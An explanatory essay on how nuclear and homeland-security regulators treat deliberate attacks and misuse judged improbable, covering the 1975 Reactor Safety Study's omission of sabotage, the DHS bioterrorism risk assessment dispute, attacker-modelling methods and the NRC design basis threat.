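# How safety regulation treats deliberate attacks and misuse judged improbable, from nuclear plants to AI

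## What is a deliberate-attack scenario, and why is it regulated apart from accidents?

A deliberate-attack scenario is one in which someone intentionally uses or damages a technology to cause harm. Examples include sabotaging a nuclear power plant, stealing a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory, and using an AI system to plan a mass killing. Regulators mostly deal with such scenarios under separate rules from accidents. They must also decide how much protection to require when an attack looks improbable, or when nobody can say how probable it is.

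Rules for attacks differ from rules for accidents because backups that make accidents rare give far less protection against a deliberate attack. A reactor, for example, needs pumps to keep water moving over its fuel. Any pump may fail at random when a bearing wears out, so the plant has a second one on standby. The second pump usually works, because wear in one doesn't affect the other. But a saboteur who wants to stop the cooling plans for the second pump as well and disables both.

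Safety engineering relies heavily on failure rates and independent backups, and a saboteur undermines both. Engineers estimate failure rates by counting how often parts break. The first large accident study to use such rates was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and nuclear materials. The study took most of its failure rates from wider industry, including fossil-fuelled power stations and chemical plants, because a few hundred reactor-years of operation had produced too few failures to estimate rates from. Nobody has comparable data on attackers. Their aims and skills vary, and an adaptive adversary, who observes the defences and changes target or method in response, can make past attacks a poor guide to future ones.

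### Hazard, safety, security and misuse

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. A reactor's main hazard is the radioactivity that builds up in its fuel, and this is the same whether a worn pipe or an intruder causes the release. Safety and security differ in the causes they address. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, uses "safety" for preventing accidents and "security" for protecting against malicious acts, according to World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security*. In its guidance series, the IAEA describes security as preventing, detecting and responding to "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts". Under that wording, an operator's honest mistake is a safety matter, however bad the result.

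Misuse means using a technology for a harmful purpose while it works as its makers intended. Someone can misuse a machine that makes DNA to order, for example, without any component failing. An analysis that starts by asking which part might fail is therefore even less useful for misuse than for sabotage, in which the attacker does break something.

Europe's nuclear safety regulators and nuclear security regulators also have separate associations. In 2017 the safety association, WENRA, decided to set up a task force with experts from both fields to find out where their work met, according to its *Interfaces between nuclear safety and nuclear security*. The IAEA's *Safety Glossary* (2016) left out security terms until specialists had revised and harmonised them, while its *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) covers both fields. Measures in one field can help or hurt the other. For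 example, a heavy locked door that slows an intruder also slows an operator hurrying to a stuck valve.

One practical reason to regulate attacks separately from accidents is secrecy. The NRC team published its accident methods in long technical appendices so that outsiders could review them critically. Publishing a security analysis in the same detail would give attackers instructions. The US federal regulations on sabotage and theft, *10 CFR 73, Physical Protection of Plants and Materials*, require reactor licensees to run an information protection system.

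### What an attacker does to the arithmetic

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates risk by multiplying the probabilities of the events leading to an accident and combining the results with the harm done. Where accidents are common, analysts can find their probability by counting them. The 1975 study used the example of cars. The United States had about 15 million car accidents in 1971, with one death for every 300 accidents, which gives roughly 50,000 deaths a year. Severe reactor accidents were too rare to count, so the analysts drew "event trees", which start from a first failure and trace each sequence of events that could follow, and "fault trees", which start from the failure of a whole system and work back to the parts that could have caused it.

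Suppose that cooling stops only if two pumps both fail, and that each pump fails on one occasion in 100 when operators call on it. The figures are invented, but the method is the standard one. The general rule is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

If the failures are independent, meaning that one pump's breakdown doesn't affect the other's chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. A third pump of the same kind would lower the chance that all of them fail to one in a million.

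Sabotage means the two pump failures are no longer independent. Once somebody has set out to disable both pumps and can reach them, the chance that the second fails along with the first is close to 1 rather than 0.01. The estimate for the first pump no longer applies either, since a record of worn bearings doesn't help predict whether a person will attack. The risk is now the chance that someone tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds, and neither number appears in any pump's maintenance history. A third pump in the same room gives the saboteur one more pump to disable, but it does not divide the risk by 100.

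Engineers already knew that redundant machines could fail together without malice. A single flood, a bad batch of parts or one careless technician may knock out several at once, which the 1975 study called a common mode failure. Suppose one pump failure in 20 comes from a cause that stops both pumps. The chance of losing both then rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 1,700. Current NRC models account for this by grouping components that the same cause could disable, such as the matching valves on redundant pumps. An attack has a similar effect, but its probability is harder to estimate from past records than that of a flood or a bad batch, and an attacker looks for the weakest point.

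Keeping backup systems far apart helps against both accidents and attacks, whereas adding copies side by side helps mainly against wear. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, contrasted two aircraft accidents. On a DC-10, a baggage door failed, buckling a structure that the hydraulic lines ran along. A Boeing 747 lost two of its three hydraulic systems when it struck runway lights at San Francisco, but the designers had kept the third far enough from the others, and the aircraft landed safely.

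Safety analysis is therefore somewhat useful to security staff. The IAEA guide *Identification of Vital Areas at Nuclear Facilities* points out that malicious acts could cause the same initial events as random failures, so existing accident models can help a plant decide what to guard. These models describe what would follow from an attack but cannot be used to estimate how likely it is.

### How the 1975 study dealt with sabotage

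Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the Reactor Safety Study over three years, with about 60 people and a budget of about $4 million. The team estimated that each reactor had about a one in 20,000 chance per year of a core melt, when its fuel overheats and melts, and a one in 100 million chance per year of an accident causing 1,000 or more early deaths.

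Many people had asked the NRC report's team to examine sabotage, but the report gives it only one paragraph, in a section on the study's limitations. That paragraph states that "no convincing way could be found" to estimate the probability of sabotage against any target. It also gives the opinion that nuclear plants would be difficult to sabotage in a way that caused great public harm, and calls for continuing precautions. The published totals therefore leave sabotage out, which has the same effect on them as giving it a probability of zero, although the team plainly did not believe the probability was zero.

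Readers of the executive summary could not have known this, because it never mentions sabotage. To the question of how the team could know that it had included all accidents, the summary's answer refers to earthquakes, floods and tornadoes and judges it unlikely that the analysts had missed anything that would significantly change the overall risk. That may have been a fair claim about accidents, but it was incomplete as a description of everything that could release radioactivity from a reactor.

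The NRC later asked an outside group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. The group criticized much of it, finding that it greatly understated its error ranges and that the executive summary described the report poorly. But they agreed with Rasmussen's team about leaving out sabotage, calling the omission "deliberate, and proper" because nobody could estimate the probability with any confidence. The Commission announced that it accepted the group's findings in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Policy Statement on Reactor Safety Study* (1979).

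The reviewers found some reassurance in a plant's heavy shielding, thick-walled pipes and emergency cooling, which make it harder to wreck. They said an attacker would find it much easier to force a shutdown and an expensive repair than to melt the core. They also cited earlier analyses for the view that the worst sabotage should do no more harm than the worst accident. The point about shielding and thick pipes is the strongest, since it holds whatever the attacker intends. Emergency cooling is less reassuring, because a determined saboteur would attack that too. And even if the worst cases are equally harmful, the risks may not be equal. The worst accident in the 1975 study caused 3,300 early deaths and had a probability of about one in a billion. That risk looked small because the probability was so low, but the probability doesn't apply to someone who is trying to cause the outcome. Lewis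 and colleagues added that sabotage remained an important issue.

The separation of attacks from accidents continues in the American Nuclear Society's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022), which sets requirements for reactor risk assessments. The standard covers hazards both inside and outside the plant. The only hazards it explicitly excludes are deliberate human threats such as sabotage and terrorism.

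In a later study for the NRC, Pacific Northwest Laboratory estimated how often sabotage or tampering might melt a core, in order to compare plant designs. Its model combined accident analyses, historical data, engineering judgement and studies of where in a plant such an event could begin. The best designs added redundancy and relied less on any single location. The same guess about how often people attack multiplies the figure for every design, so a bad guess makes the absolute frequencies wrong but can leave the comparison valid. Interest in such methods has revived, and *Risk-informed Physical Security Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants* (Yadav, Christian and colleagues, 2022) describes recent work by industry, government and national laboratories to apply risk methods to plant security.

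### Three meanings of "speculative"

People who want to set an attack scenario aside often call it speculative. The word has at least three meanings, and each requires different evidence.

In the first sense, the scenario is *thought improbable*, meaning that someone has judged its likelihood to be low. Lewis and colleagues, for example, judged conventional war probably less likely in countries with nuclear weapons than elsewhere. A critic can dispute this kind of judgment with historical evidence, intelligence reports or a better estimate.

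In the second sense the scenario is *impossible to quantify*, which is what Rasmussen's 1975 team said about sabotage. This describes the limits of what analysts know and is not evidence that the true probability is low. Those limits can also change. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, published WASH-740, a study of major reactor accidents. It called their probability "exceedingly low" but said that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, as ANS's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts. Eighteen years later Rasmussen's team published probabilities for such accidents to the nearest power of ten. The numbers were less reliable than they looked, but people could now produce estimates and argue over them. Whether attacks will also become quantifiable is a separate question, because attackers, unlike reactor parts, can respond to being studied.

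In the third sense, the scenario has *never been shown to be feasible*. Sabotage that melts a core and kills large numbers of the public was speculative in this sense in 1975, when commercial reactors of the type under study had run for some 200 reactor-years without a fuel melt from any cause. Feasibility is partly an engineering question, so tests or analysis can show that a scenario is feasible or that it is impossible. For example, it is impossible, rather than speculative, for a saboteur to make a power reactor explode like an atomic bomb, because its fuel contains too little of the necessary uranium.

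The senses are easy to confuse. In the 1975 paragraph on sabotage, the team first says it has no estimate and then, within two sentences, says it thinks success would be difficult. A hurried reader could wrongly conclude that the team had found the risk to be small.

### What a regulator can do

A regulator who faces a scenario of this kind has roughly five courses open, and can combine them.

The easiest way for a regulator to respond to a scenario is to ignore it, but a regulator does so only when no rule anywhere covers the scenario. Leaving sabotage out of a risk calculation does not count as ignoring it if another office is dealing with it. The NRC, for example, was tightening its security standards in the same years that its accident study left sabotage out.

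The agency can instead study the scenario and disclose its findings, including what it could not determine. Lewis and colleagues recommended a similar approach for accidents with poor data. They said analysts should map how events could unfold and state the limits of their knowledge, "without pressure to quantify" what they can only bound. Disclosure informs the public and the courts, but it does not by itself stop attackers.

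A third approach is to require protection up to a stated limit. US rules do this for nuclear plants through the design basis threat, the regulator's description of the strongest attacker that a licensed facility must be able to defeat. The operator then knows what protection to build and pay for. But someone still has to decide where to set the limit, and an attacker stronger than the one described may get through.

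Beyond that limit, or instead of setting one, the regulator can leave defense to the state's police and armed forces. This makes sense when the threat is a foreign army, which no electricity company could be expected to fight. It works less well when the police would arrive after the damage was done, and a company may be tempted to count on help that nobody has firmly promised.

Finally, the state can restrict the technology itself. Lewis and colleagues came close to this. They wrote that nobody could neglect the possibility of conventional war in much of the world, and that damaged reactors there could add substantially to the danger to the public, so reactors in those places should have different designs and sites. A government can go further and refuse the licence altogether. That protects against attackers of any strength, but it also gives up whatever good the technology would have done.

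## Can the probability of a deliberate attack be estimated?

A regulator choosing among these courses would want to know how likely an attack is. Rasmussen's team gave up on estimating that probability in 1975. After September 11, 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to decide which targets to protect first, and it returned to estimating probabilities. The national laboratories proposed probabilistic risk assessment, the method engineers had developed for reactor accidents, as Brown and Cox (2011) recount in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*.

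Twenty years of argument over that choice suggest that analysts can roughly estimate how often familiar kinds of attack happen worldwide over decades, but nobody has shown that they can do so for a particular plant. Treating a guess about one plant as a fixed number can also lead a regulator to protect the wrong thing.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The formula at the centre of the argument is

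Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence.

Threat is the probability that someone attacks a target, vulnerability is the probability that an attack would succeed, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. Suppose the chance that someone attacks a dam this year is 1 in 100, the chance that the attack succeeds is 1 in 2, and a successful attack would cause a loss of $200 million. The risk is 0.01 × 0.5 × $200 million, or $1 million a year. An analyst can repeat the calculation for every dam, port and refinery and rank them by risk.

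DHS used this reasoning in an infrastructure protection framework called RAMCAP (Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection). The department also required "risk matrices", grids that set threat against consequence, in grant applications. Its 2006 bioterrorism assessment used a much more elaborate version. The first term, the probability of an attack, was always the hardest to estimate. Estimating it from past attacks assumes that analysts know all the possible outcomes, and for terrorism they don't, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil industry has new risk factor* points out.

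Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, used RAMCAP as an example to argue that such methods can misdirect spending, partly because the formula ignores correlations between its terms. If a gate is unguarded on half of all days, and an attack succeeds only on those days and causes a loss of 100, then average vulnerability is 0.5 and the formula gives an expected loss of 50 per attack. That is correct if the attacker picks a day at random, but an attacker who watches the gate first will come on an unguarded day, so the expected loss is 100. An analyst could avoid this mistake by estimating the chance of success on the days when attacks happen, but that requires knowing how the attacker picks the day.

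The formula also measures the size of a risk, not how much a given sum of money would reduce it. A large risk that nobody can reduce therefore ranks above a smaller one that a fence would remove. Because the formula scores each target separately, it gives little help in dividing a budget among them.

### When the attacker can choose the target

An example with two plants and invented figures shows how much the risk depends on the attacker. An attack on plant A has a 0.8 probability of success, and a successful attack causes a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 80. An attack on plant B has a 0.5 probability of success and would cause a loss of 120, so the expected loss is 60. The regulator can harden plant A, reducing the probability of success there to 0.2 and the expected loss to 20.

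An analyst who assumes one attack, equally likely at each plant, averages the losses at the two plants. On that assumption, hardening plant A cuts the expected loss from 70 to 40.

An adaptive adversary who wants to do the most damage attacks plant A before the hardening and plant B after it. Expected loss falls from 80 to 60, so the hardening reduces it by 20, not 30. If this adversary attacks only when the expected loss is at least 70, plant A met that threshold before the hardening and neither plant meets it afterward. There is then no attack, and the hardening reduces expected loss by the full 80.

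| Assumption about the attacker | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to attack either plant | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Picks the plant with the larger expected loss | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Picks the same way, but needs at least 70 to bother | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The analyst's figure may be too high or too low, so adding a safety margin won't fix it. The figure is also a poor guide to how much hardening to buy. Against the attacker in the second row, cutting the success rate at A from 0.8 to 0.6 achieves the whole saving of 20, because both plants then have an expected loss of 60. Cutting it further to 0.2 saves nothing more unless the regulator also hardens B, yet the analyst would count another saving of 20. Against the attacker in the third row, any success rate at A below 0.7 is enough.

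All three rows assume that somebody is ready to attack. If the chance of that is 1 in 100, every figure is divided by 100 and the comparison between the rows stays the same. But whether the hardening is worth its price depends on that chance, and break-even analysis, covered later, addresses this question.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker who learns of the defender's estimates can make them wrong. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, since the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, since they may not work, and carries out the one in the middle. The two attacks the experts ranked most likely now have a probability of zero. A different attacker, unsure what will work, might carry out whichever attack the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed. In that case the top-ranked attack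 always happens, even if the defender ranked the attacks at random.

DHS could deal with both problems by keeping its analysis secret, but secrecy doesn't help in a third example, where the attacker does some research. Two attacks, A and B, would each kill a million people if they succeeded. The attacker and the defender both believe that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts the deaths from that attack to 100,000, or partly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000.

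If the attacker goes for B, the defender should protect only against B, which leaves 60,000 expected deaths, compared with 120,000 if the defender splits the budget. Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker goes ahead; otherwise the attacker turns to A. Protecting only against B now leaves 180,000 expected deaths, 120,000 of them from A, while splitting the budget leaves 144,000. A defender who ignores what the attacker can learn therefore chooses badly, even with correct estimates of both success rates.

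The probability of attack A in this example is 0, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on what the attacker can find out. Brown and Cox call such a range an uncertainty set. They recommend choosing the protection whose worst result across the set is least bad, rather than relying on a single probability.

They also show that a long record of past attacks can mislead. In their invented data, 46% of 1,100 type A attacks succeeded but only 11% of 1,011 type B attacks did, so a defender would strengthen the defences against type A. However, elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks, and ordinary attackers carried out nearly all of the type B attacks. Both groups succeeded more often with type B. Elite attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary attackers 5% with A and 10% with B. If the defender pushed attackers from A to B, each group's success rate would roughly double.

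### The dispute over the bioterrorism assessment

These objections had already come up over a real programme. A 2004 presidential directive told DHS to assess biological threats every two years to guide biodefence spending. The first assessment, in 2006, ranked 28 disease agents by risk. According to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), dozens of experts gave probabilities for each step of an attack, such as choosing a target and acquiring an agent. Computer models multiplied these along an event tree and combined them with the expected harm, which the main analysis measured in deaths (National Research Council, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, 2008).

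DHS had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the assessment. The council's committee objected most to representing terrorists' decisions only by probabilities that experts had guessed. The council wrote that the probability that an adversary will choose a course of action "should be an output ...". The committee also found mathematical errors and disease models more detailed than the data could support. It advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults. The committee still said that probability theory suited the task and that no alternative was needed.

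Parnell and four other committee members used September 11 to illustrate how the DHS method could understate risk. Experts using it would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda's choosing the World Trade Center and to its choosing aircraft as weapons, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. The illustration is weaker than it seems, because any plot described in enough detail is improbable beforehand, and an analyst can still get a substantial total by adding up the risks of all possible plots. Multiplying does give the wrong result if experts treat the choices of target and weapon as independent, because a group that wants to destroy a skyscraper picks a weapon that can do it.

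DHS (2008) disputed a draft of the council's report. It admitted to one mathematical error but said the error had not affected the results. It also said that a second, simpler method had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. This gives some support to the ranking, but less if both methods relied on the same expert judgments. DHS added that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning. It said committee member Stephen Pollock had agreed at a meeting that analysts could do this.

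The probability can be estimated, but an estimate answers only part of the objection. In the two-plant example, a well-informed expert could correctly predict that the attacker will almost certainly choose plant A, but that prediction becomes useless once the regulator hardens A. A single set of probabilities doesn't include the new predictions the expert would have to make for each defence the regulator might consider.

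DHS had also commissioned a note from two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who reviewed the literature and polled prominent colleagues, including Vicki Bier and Ralph Keeney, as the DHS attachments show. DHS concluded from the note that using probabilities of terrorist decisions as inputs was at best reasonable and at worst a matter of scientific debate. In 2010 Ezell, von Winterfeldt and three co-authors published a fuller defence, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since one of the co-authors, Steve Bennett, had managed the assessment for DHS, and Gerald Brown, who wrote the 2011 critique with Cox, had sat on the council's committee.

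Ezell and co-authors called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They argued that every probability, whether of an attack, an earthquake or an equipment failure, depends on what the analyst currently knows. On this view, an analyst can estimate the probability of a human choice, just as a bookmaker gives odds on a chess match, and revise it when new intelligence arrives. Ezell also complained that the critics' toy examples did not prove that their preferred methods would work on full-sized problems.

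The defence refutes the claim that an attack can't have a probability. It doesn't address the problem that defenders may change the probability by acting on it, which doesn't happen with earthquakes. The toy examples disprove the claim that the formula is a reliable guide in general, since one counterexample is enough. But Ezell is right that they don't show how often the formula fails in practice or that anything else works better. DHS publicly promised, in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, to adopt the council's "credible, substantiated" recommendations.

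DHS reported its results on a relative scale and did not publish the constant needed to convert them to absolute values. Even if its ranking of disease agents had been perfect, readers could not have told whether the top-ranked risk was large or small, which is a regulator's main question. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a policy group in Washington, similarly complained that the assessment did not indicate how concerned to be about bioterrorism compared with other threats.

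### Modelling the attacker's decision

The critics' alternative is to work out what the attacker would do from the attacker's own point of view. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the 2008 report, describes three ways to do so: a decision tree in which the terrorist picks the most damaging branch, a game-theory model, and a "defender-attacker-defender" model. The last of these has three stages. The defender chooses investments *d*, such as a vaccine stockpile. The attacker sees them and chooses an attack *a*. The defender then responds with whatever measures *m* the earlier investments made possible, such as handing out the vaccine. The defender looks for the *d* that achieves

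min over *d* of max over *a* of min over *m* of damage(*d*, *a*, *m*).

The defender chooses the investments that leave the smallest loss after the attacker makes the worst attack still possible and the defender limits the damage. The second row of the two-plant table is a small example of this, but it leaves out the defender's response after the attack.

DHS objected that real terrorists don't know which choices will do the most harm. Even the US government, after years of work on such models, can't always predict the consequences of a biological attack. A realistic model would need data on the consequences that terrorists expect, which nobody has. The council's report contains a partial answer, which is that the defender does better than the model predicts if the attacker has a goal other than doing the most harm. The model's result is therefore an upper limit on the damage, provided the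 model includes all the attacks open to the attacker. But a regulator who plans for that limit may spend heavily on an attack that no actual group would choose.

Models of this kind can help people decide where to put protection, but they don't show whether anyone will attack. The committee advised DHS to delete the stage of its event tree that estimated how often terrorist groups start an attack, calling it "a distracting embellishment". But a regulator needs that estimate to decide whether to require any protection at all.

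The council also recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to beat the defenders. It is fairly cheap and finds weaknesses the defenders have overlooked, but the committee noted that it does not directly help in choosing between different kinds of defence.

### Asking experts

Expert elicitation, the structured collection of probability judgments from specialists, is the usual way to estimate the missing probability. Brown and Cox point out that the experts may disagree and that nobody can independently reproduce their answers. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political forecasting as showing that experts' probabilities for what nations, combatants and leaders will do tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. That study covered political events in general, so it gives reason to doubt attack forecasts but doesn't measure their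 accuracy.

The spread of experts' estimates matters as much as their average. DHS asked its experts for ranges of probabilities, but the council showed that DHS's calculation would have given the same result with only the averages. The experts' disagreement therefore had no effect on the ranking. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 1,000. Their average is about 1 in 20, which neither expert believes, and it hides a hundredfold disagreement from decision-makers.

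Checking such forecasts afterwards is hard too. In late 2008 a commission created by Congress concluded that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless governments acted decisively. Mauroni (2014), in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism*, noted that the deadline had passed without such an attack on America. But the forecast covered the whole world and depended on what governments did, and one period without an attack is only weak evidence against a probability slightly above 50%.

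Elicitation can record what informed people think and how much they disagree, and it can draw on intelligence that isn't in any database, but it can't produce a reliable frequency when evidence is lacking.

### Extrapolating from past attacks

The remaining method estimates the probability from data on past attacks. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked how surprising September 11 was, given the record of smaller attacks. They used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. Attacks become rarer as the death toll rises, but only slowly. For attacks that killed ten or more people, the data fit a power law, under which an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare.

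They removed September 11 from the data, fitted a curve to the remaining large attacks, and extended it to 2,749 deaths, the reported toll in New York. To allow for chance in the record, they repeated the fit on 10,000 random resamplings of it. One version gave each deadly attack a chance of about 1 in 37,000 of being that large. The chance of at least one among all the attacks in the database is then

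1 − (1 − 1/37,000)^13,274 ≈ 0.30.

Another curve, the log-normal, fit the record about equally well and gave a probability of 11%. Across all the main versions of the analysis, the estimates ranged from 11% to 35%. The estimates differ because the curves extend so far beyond the rest of the data. The next largest attack killed about 500 people.

Even a threefold range is narrow enough to rule out the idea that an attack on that scale was a freak event that nobody could have taken into account. Using only attacks before September 11 gives a similar result, so an analyst in the 1990s who dismissed such an attack as too improbable to consider would have been wrong on the evidence then available.

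Forecasts are less reliable. For the decade from 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard put the chance of another attack of that size at 19% to 46% if terrorism continued at its 2007 level of about 2,000 deadly attacks a year. With 400 attacks a year the range was 4% to 12%, and with 10,000 it was 64% to 94%. The estimate depends mostly on the number of attacks, which they assumed rather than predicted. They also assumed that the underlying process stays the same and that the size of one attack doesn't affect the size of another. Paddock (2013) reports in *Editorial* that statisticians who discussed the paper questioned the second of these assumptions and the choice of model for such rare events.

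White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, used the killing of US presidents to show how extrapolating from past attacks can go wrong. In 1864, the record would have suggested no assassinations in the next 40 years, but there were three. By 1902, the previous 40 years would have suggested five in the twentieth century, but there was one. White also observed that a risk of 11% to 35% over 40 years sounds alarming, while the same risk per day sounds negligible. He put the daily risk at around 1 in 100,000, though the upper end is nearer 1 in 34,000. An official who calls an attack improbable should therefore say over what period.

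Insurers and governments can use a worldwide figure of this kind to plan for large losses. It is of little use for estimating the risk from methods with hardly any history. Chemical and biological attacks have been rare at every size, and forecasters have even fewer past cases of AI-enabled attacks to work from. The figure also does not show whether a particular safeguard works, because the record already includes the effects of whatever prevention was in place. A nuclear regulator would have to divide the figure among thousands of possible targets, and the right division depends on how attackers choose between them.

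## How do nuclear regulators decide which attackers a plant must withstand?

US security rules for reactors set a design basis threat that every plant must be able to defeat, which avoids having to estimate how likely an attack is. The regulator still has to judge how strong an attacker a private company should have to fight, and what evidence should decide that.

### Where the company's duty ends

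In 1967, the Atomic Energy Commission set the outer limit on the attacks a reactor must be designed to withstand. Paul Siegel had opposed the licensing of two reactors at Turkey Point, on the Florida coast south of Miami, because he thought their design should protect against an attack from Cuba. The Commission rejected his argument by adopting a rule, 10 CFR 50.13. It says that a company applying for a reactor licence need not include features specifically to protect against attacks or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person".

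The Commission reasoned that nobody could practicably design a reactor to survive the full range of modern weapons, and that defending the country was a job for the armed forces and security agencies. It also said that any prediction about whether another country would attack a given plant was extremely speculative, and that investigating this would involve sensitive military and diplomatic information.

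In *Siegel v. AEC* (1968), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule. Siegel had relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which requires the regulator to protect the "common defense and security". The court took that phrase to cover things like keeping nuclear material and secrets out of the wrong hands. It found no sign that Congress wanted companies to build reactors that could withstand an enemy attack.

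The argument that a power company can't stop a missile is stronger than the argument that an attack is speculative, because it would still hold if war made an attack on a plant likely.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine supports the practical argument, because no guard force that a power company could hire would have stopped an army. It weakens the other argument, because regulators can no longer call a state's attack on a working nuclear plant purely theoretical. Russian troops seized the closed Chernobyl site on 24 February 2022. On 4 March they took Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear plant, after fighting that set a training building on fire. Zaporizhzhia has since lost its outside power supply several times and relied on emergency diesel generators to cool its fuel. In February 2025 a drone pierced the shelter over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor.

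The generators at Zaporizhzhia also point to a gap in the 1967 rule. Stored fuel, spare generators and reserves of water help a plant survive a loss of power whatever the cause, and a company can provide them without having to fight an attacker. Safety rules already require some of them in case of accidents, but the 1967 rule exempts applicants from adding more in case of war. This exemption is easier to defend in the United States than in a country with a hostile neighbour. Lewis and colleagues thought in 1978 that reactors in such countries should be designed and sited differently.

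The words "or other person" make the limit unclear, since a terrorist group could also be an enemy of the United States. In practice the NRC uses a different test. According to its *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the design basis threat covers what "private security forces should reasonably have to defend" against. That test depends more on the attackers' weapons and numbers than on who sent them, which is practical because guards can't check an intruder's allegiance before responding.

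### From intelligence reports to a guard force

NRC staff have reviewed threats with intelligence and law enforcement agencies since 1979. They look for tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for, and other federal agencies comment on the results. The commissioners then decide which threats a plant must withstand. The NRC does not try to cover every conceivable attack, or even the worst one, because "there is no theoretical limit to what attack scenarios can be conceived".

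To set the number of attackers after September 11, the staff analysed the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years, including the few very large ones. They compared the results with earlier analyses to look for long-term trends. They also studied the much smaller number of assaults on guarded sites, along with terrorists' training manuals. This is a reasonable use of past attacks, because the staff used them to estimate how large attacking groups tend to be without trying to forecast when one will strike. But an adaptive adversary can bring more people than earlier groups did.

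Counting the attackers in a past attack also takes judgment. Nineteen hijackers carried out the September 11 attacks, and several members of the public wanted plants to prepare for a comparable number. The NRC disagreed, citing a government report that described four separate but coordinated hijackings, which would make the typical group about five people. But the FBI had counted the attacks as one act by four teams. The NRC said it took both views into account in its statistical analysis, but it did not reveal the number of attackers it chose.

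A regulation, 10 CFR 73.1, describes the public part of the threat. In it, attackers may come as one group or several, through one entrance or many. They are willing to kill or be killed and know enough about the plant to identify the equipment that matters. An employee may help them by passing on information or taking part in the attack. They may also use vehicle bombs, on land or water, and cyber attacks.

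The number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bombs are in separate documents that only cleared people with a need to know may read. If these details were published, an attacker would know how much force is enough to overcome a plant's defenses. But the NRC can change these documents without a public rulemaking, as long as the changes fit the wording of the regulation. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the regulation alone whether the threat that plants must withstand has become stronger or weaker.

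Each operator then plans how to defend its plant against this threat. It identifies "target sets", which are combinations of equipment and operator actions that attackers would have to disable or prevent together to cause the damage the rules are meant to prevent. In the earlier example of a reactor with two cooling pumps, the two pumps would form one target set, and the guards would succeed if they saved either one. The operator arranges fences, alarms, cameras, barriers and guards to detect intruders, confirm what they are, block them and stop them. Current rules require at least ten armed responders. The operator sets all this out in security, training and contingency plans, plus a cybersecurity plan.

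### How attacks elsewhere raised the standard

The NRC has usually strengthened the design basis threat after an event outside the nuclear industry. In February 1993 an intruder drove a car through a gate at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and into the turbine building. Less than three weeks later, terrorists set off a bomb in a van under the World Trade Center. In 1994 the NRC added vehicle bombs to the design basis threat and required plants to install barriers against them. Nobody had used such a bomb against a US reactor, but the two events showed that a vehicle could get into a plant and that terrorists in the United States would use one as a bomb. The NRC acted on that evidence without first estimating the probability of such an attack.

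After September 11, the NRC again reviewed the threat that plants must withstand, and on 29 April 2003 it issued orders requiring them to defend against a stronger one. Plants had to add guards, patrols and barriers, check vehicles farther from the buildings, and screen workers more thoroughly.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had arrived at the new threat. Its *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) found the process generally logical and well defined, but criticised the industry's part in it. NRC staff had sent the industry a draft while still assessing the threat, and then removed some weapons the industry had objected to. NRC officials attributed the changes to further study of the intelligence. The GAO did not disprove this, but said the sequence made it appear that the staff had considered what the industry thought it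 could reasonably defend against, rather than the threat alone. It also found that the commissioners lacked clear criteria for deciding what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to do.

Operators know what their guards can manage, so the NRC has good reason to consult them. The timing matters because the NRC has to judge both what weapons terrorists may have and what weapons guards can be expected to face. If it first finds that terrorists may well have a certain weapon and then decides that guards can't be expected to face it, the government knows that somebody else must deal with the danger. If the weapon is dropped during the threat assessment, perhaps nobody will. The GAO recommended keeping the staff who assess threats away from the industry until those staff had made their recommendations.

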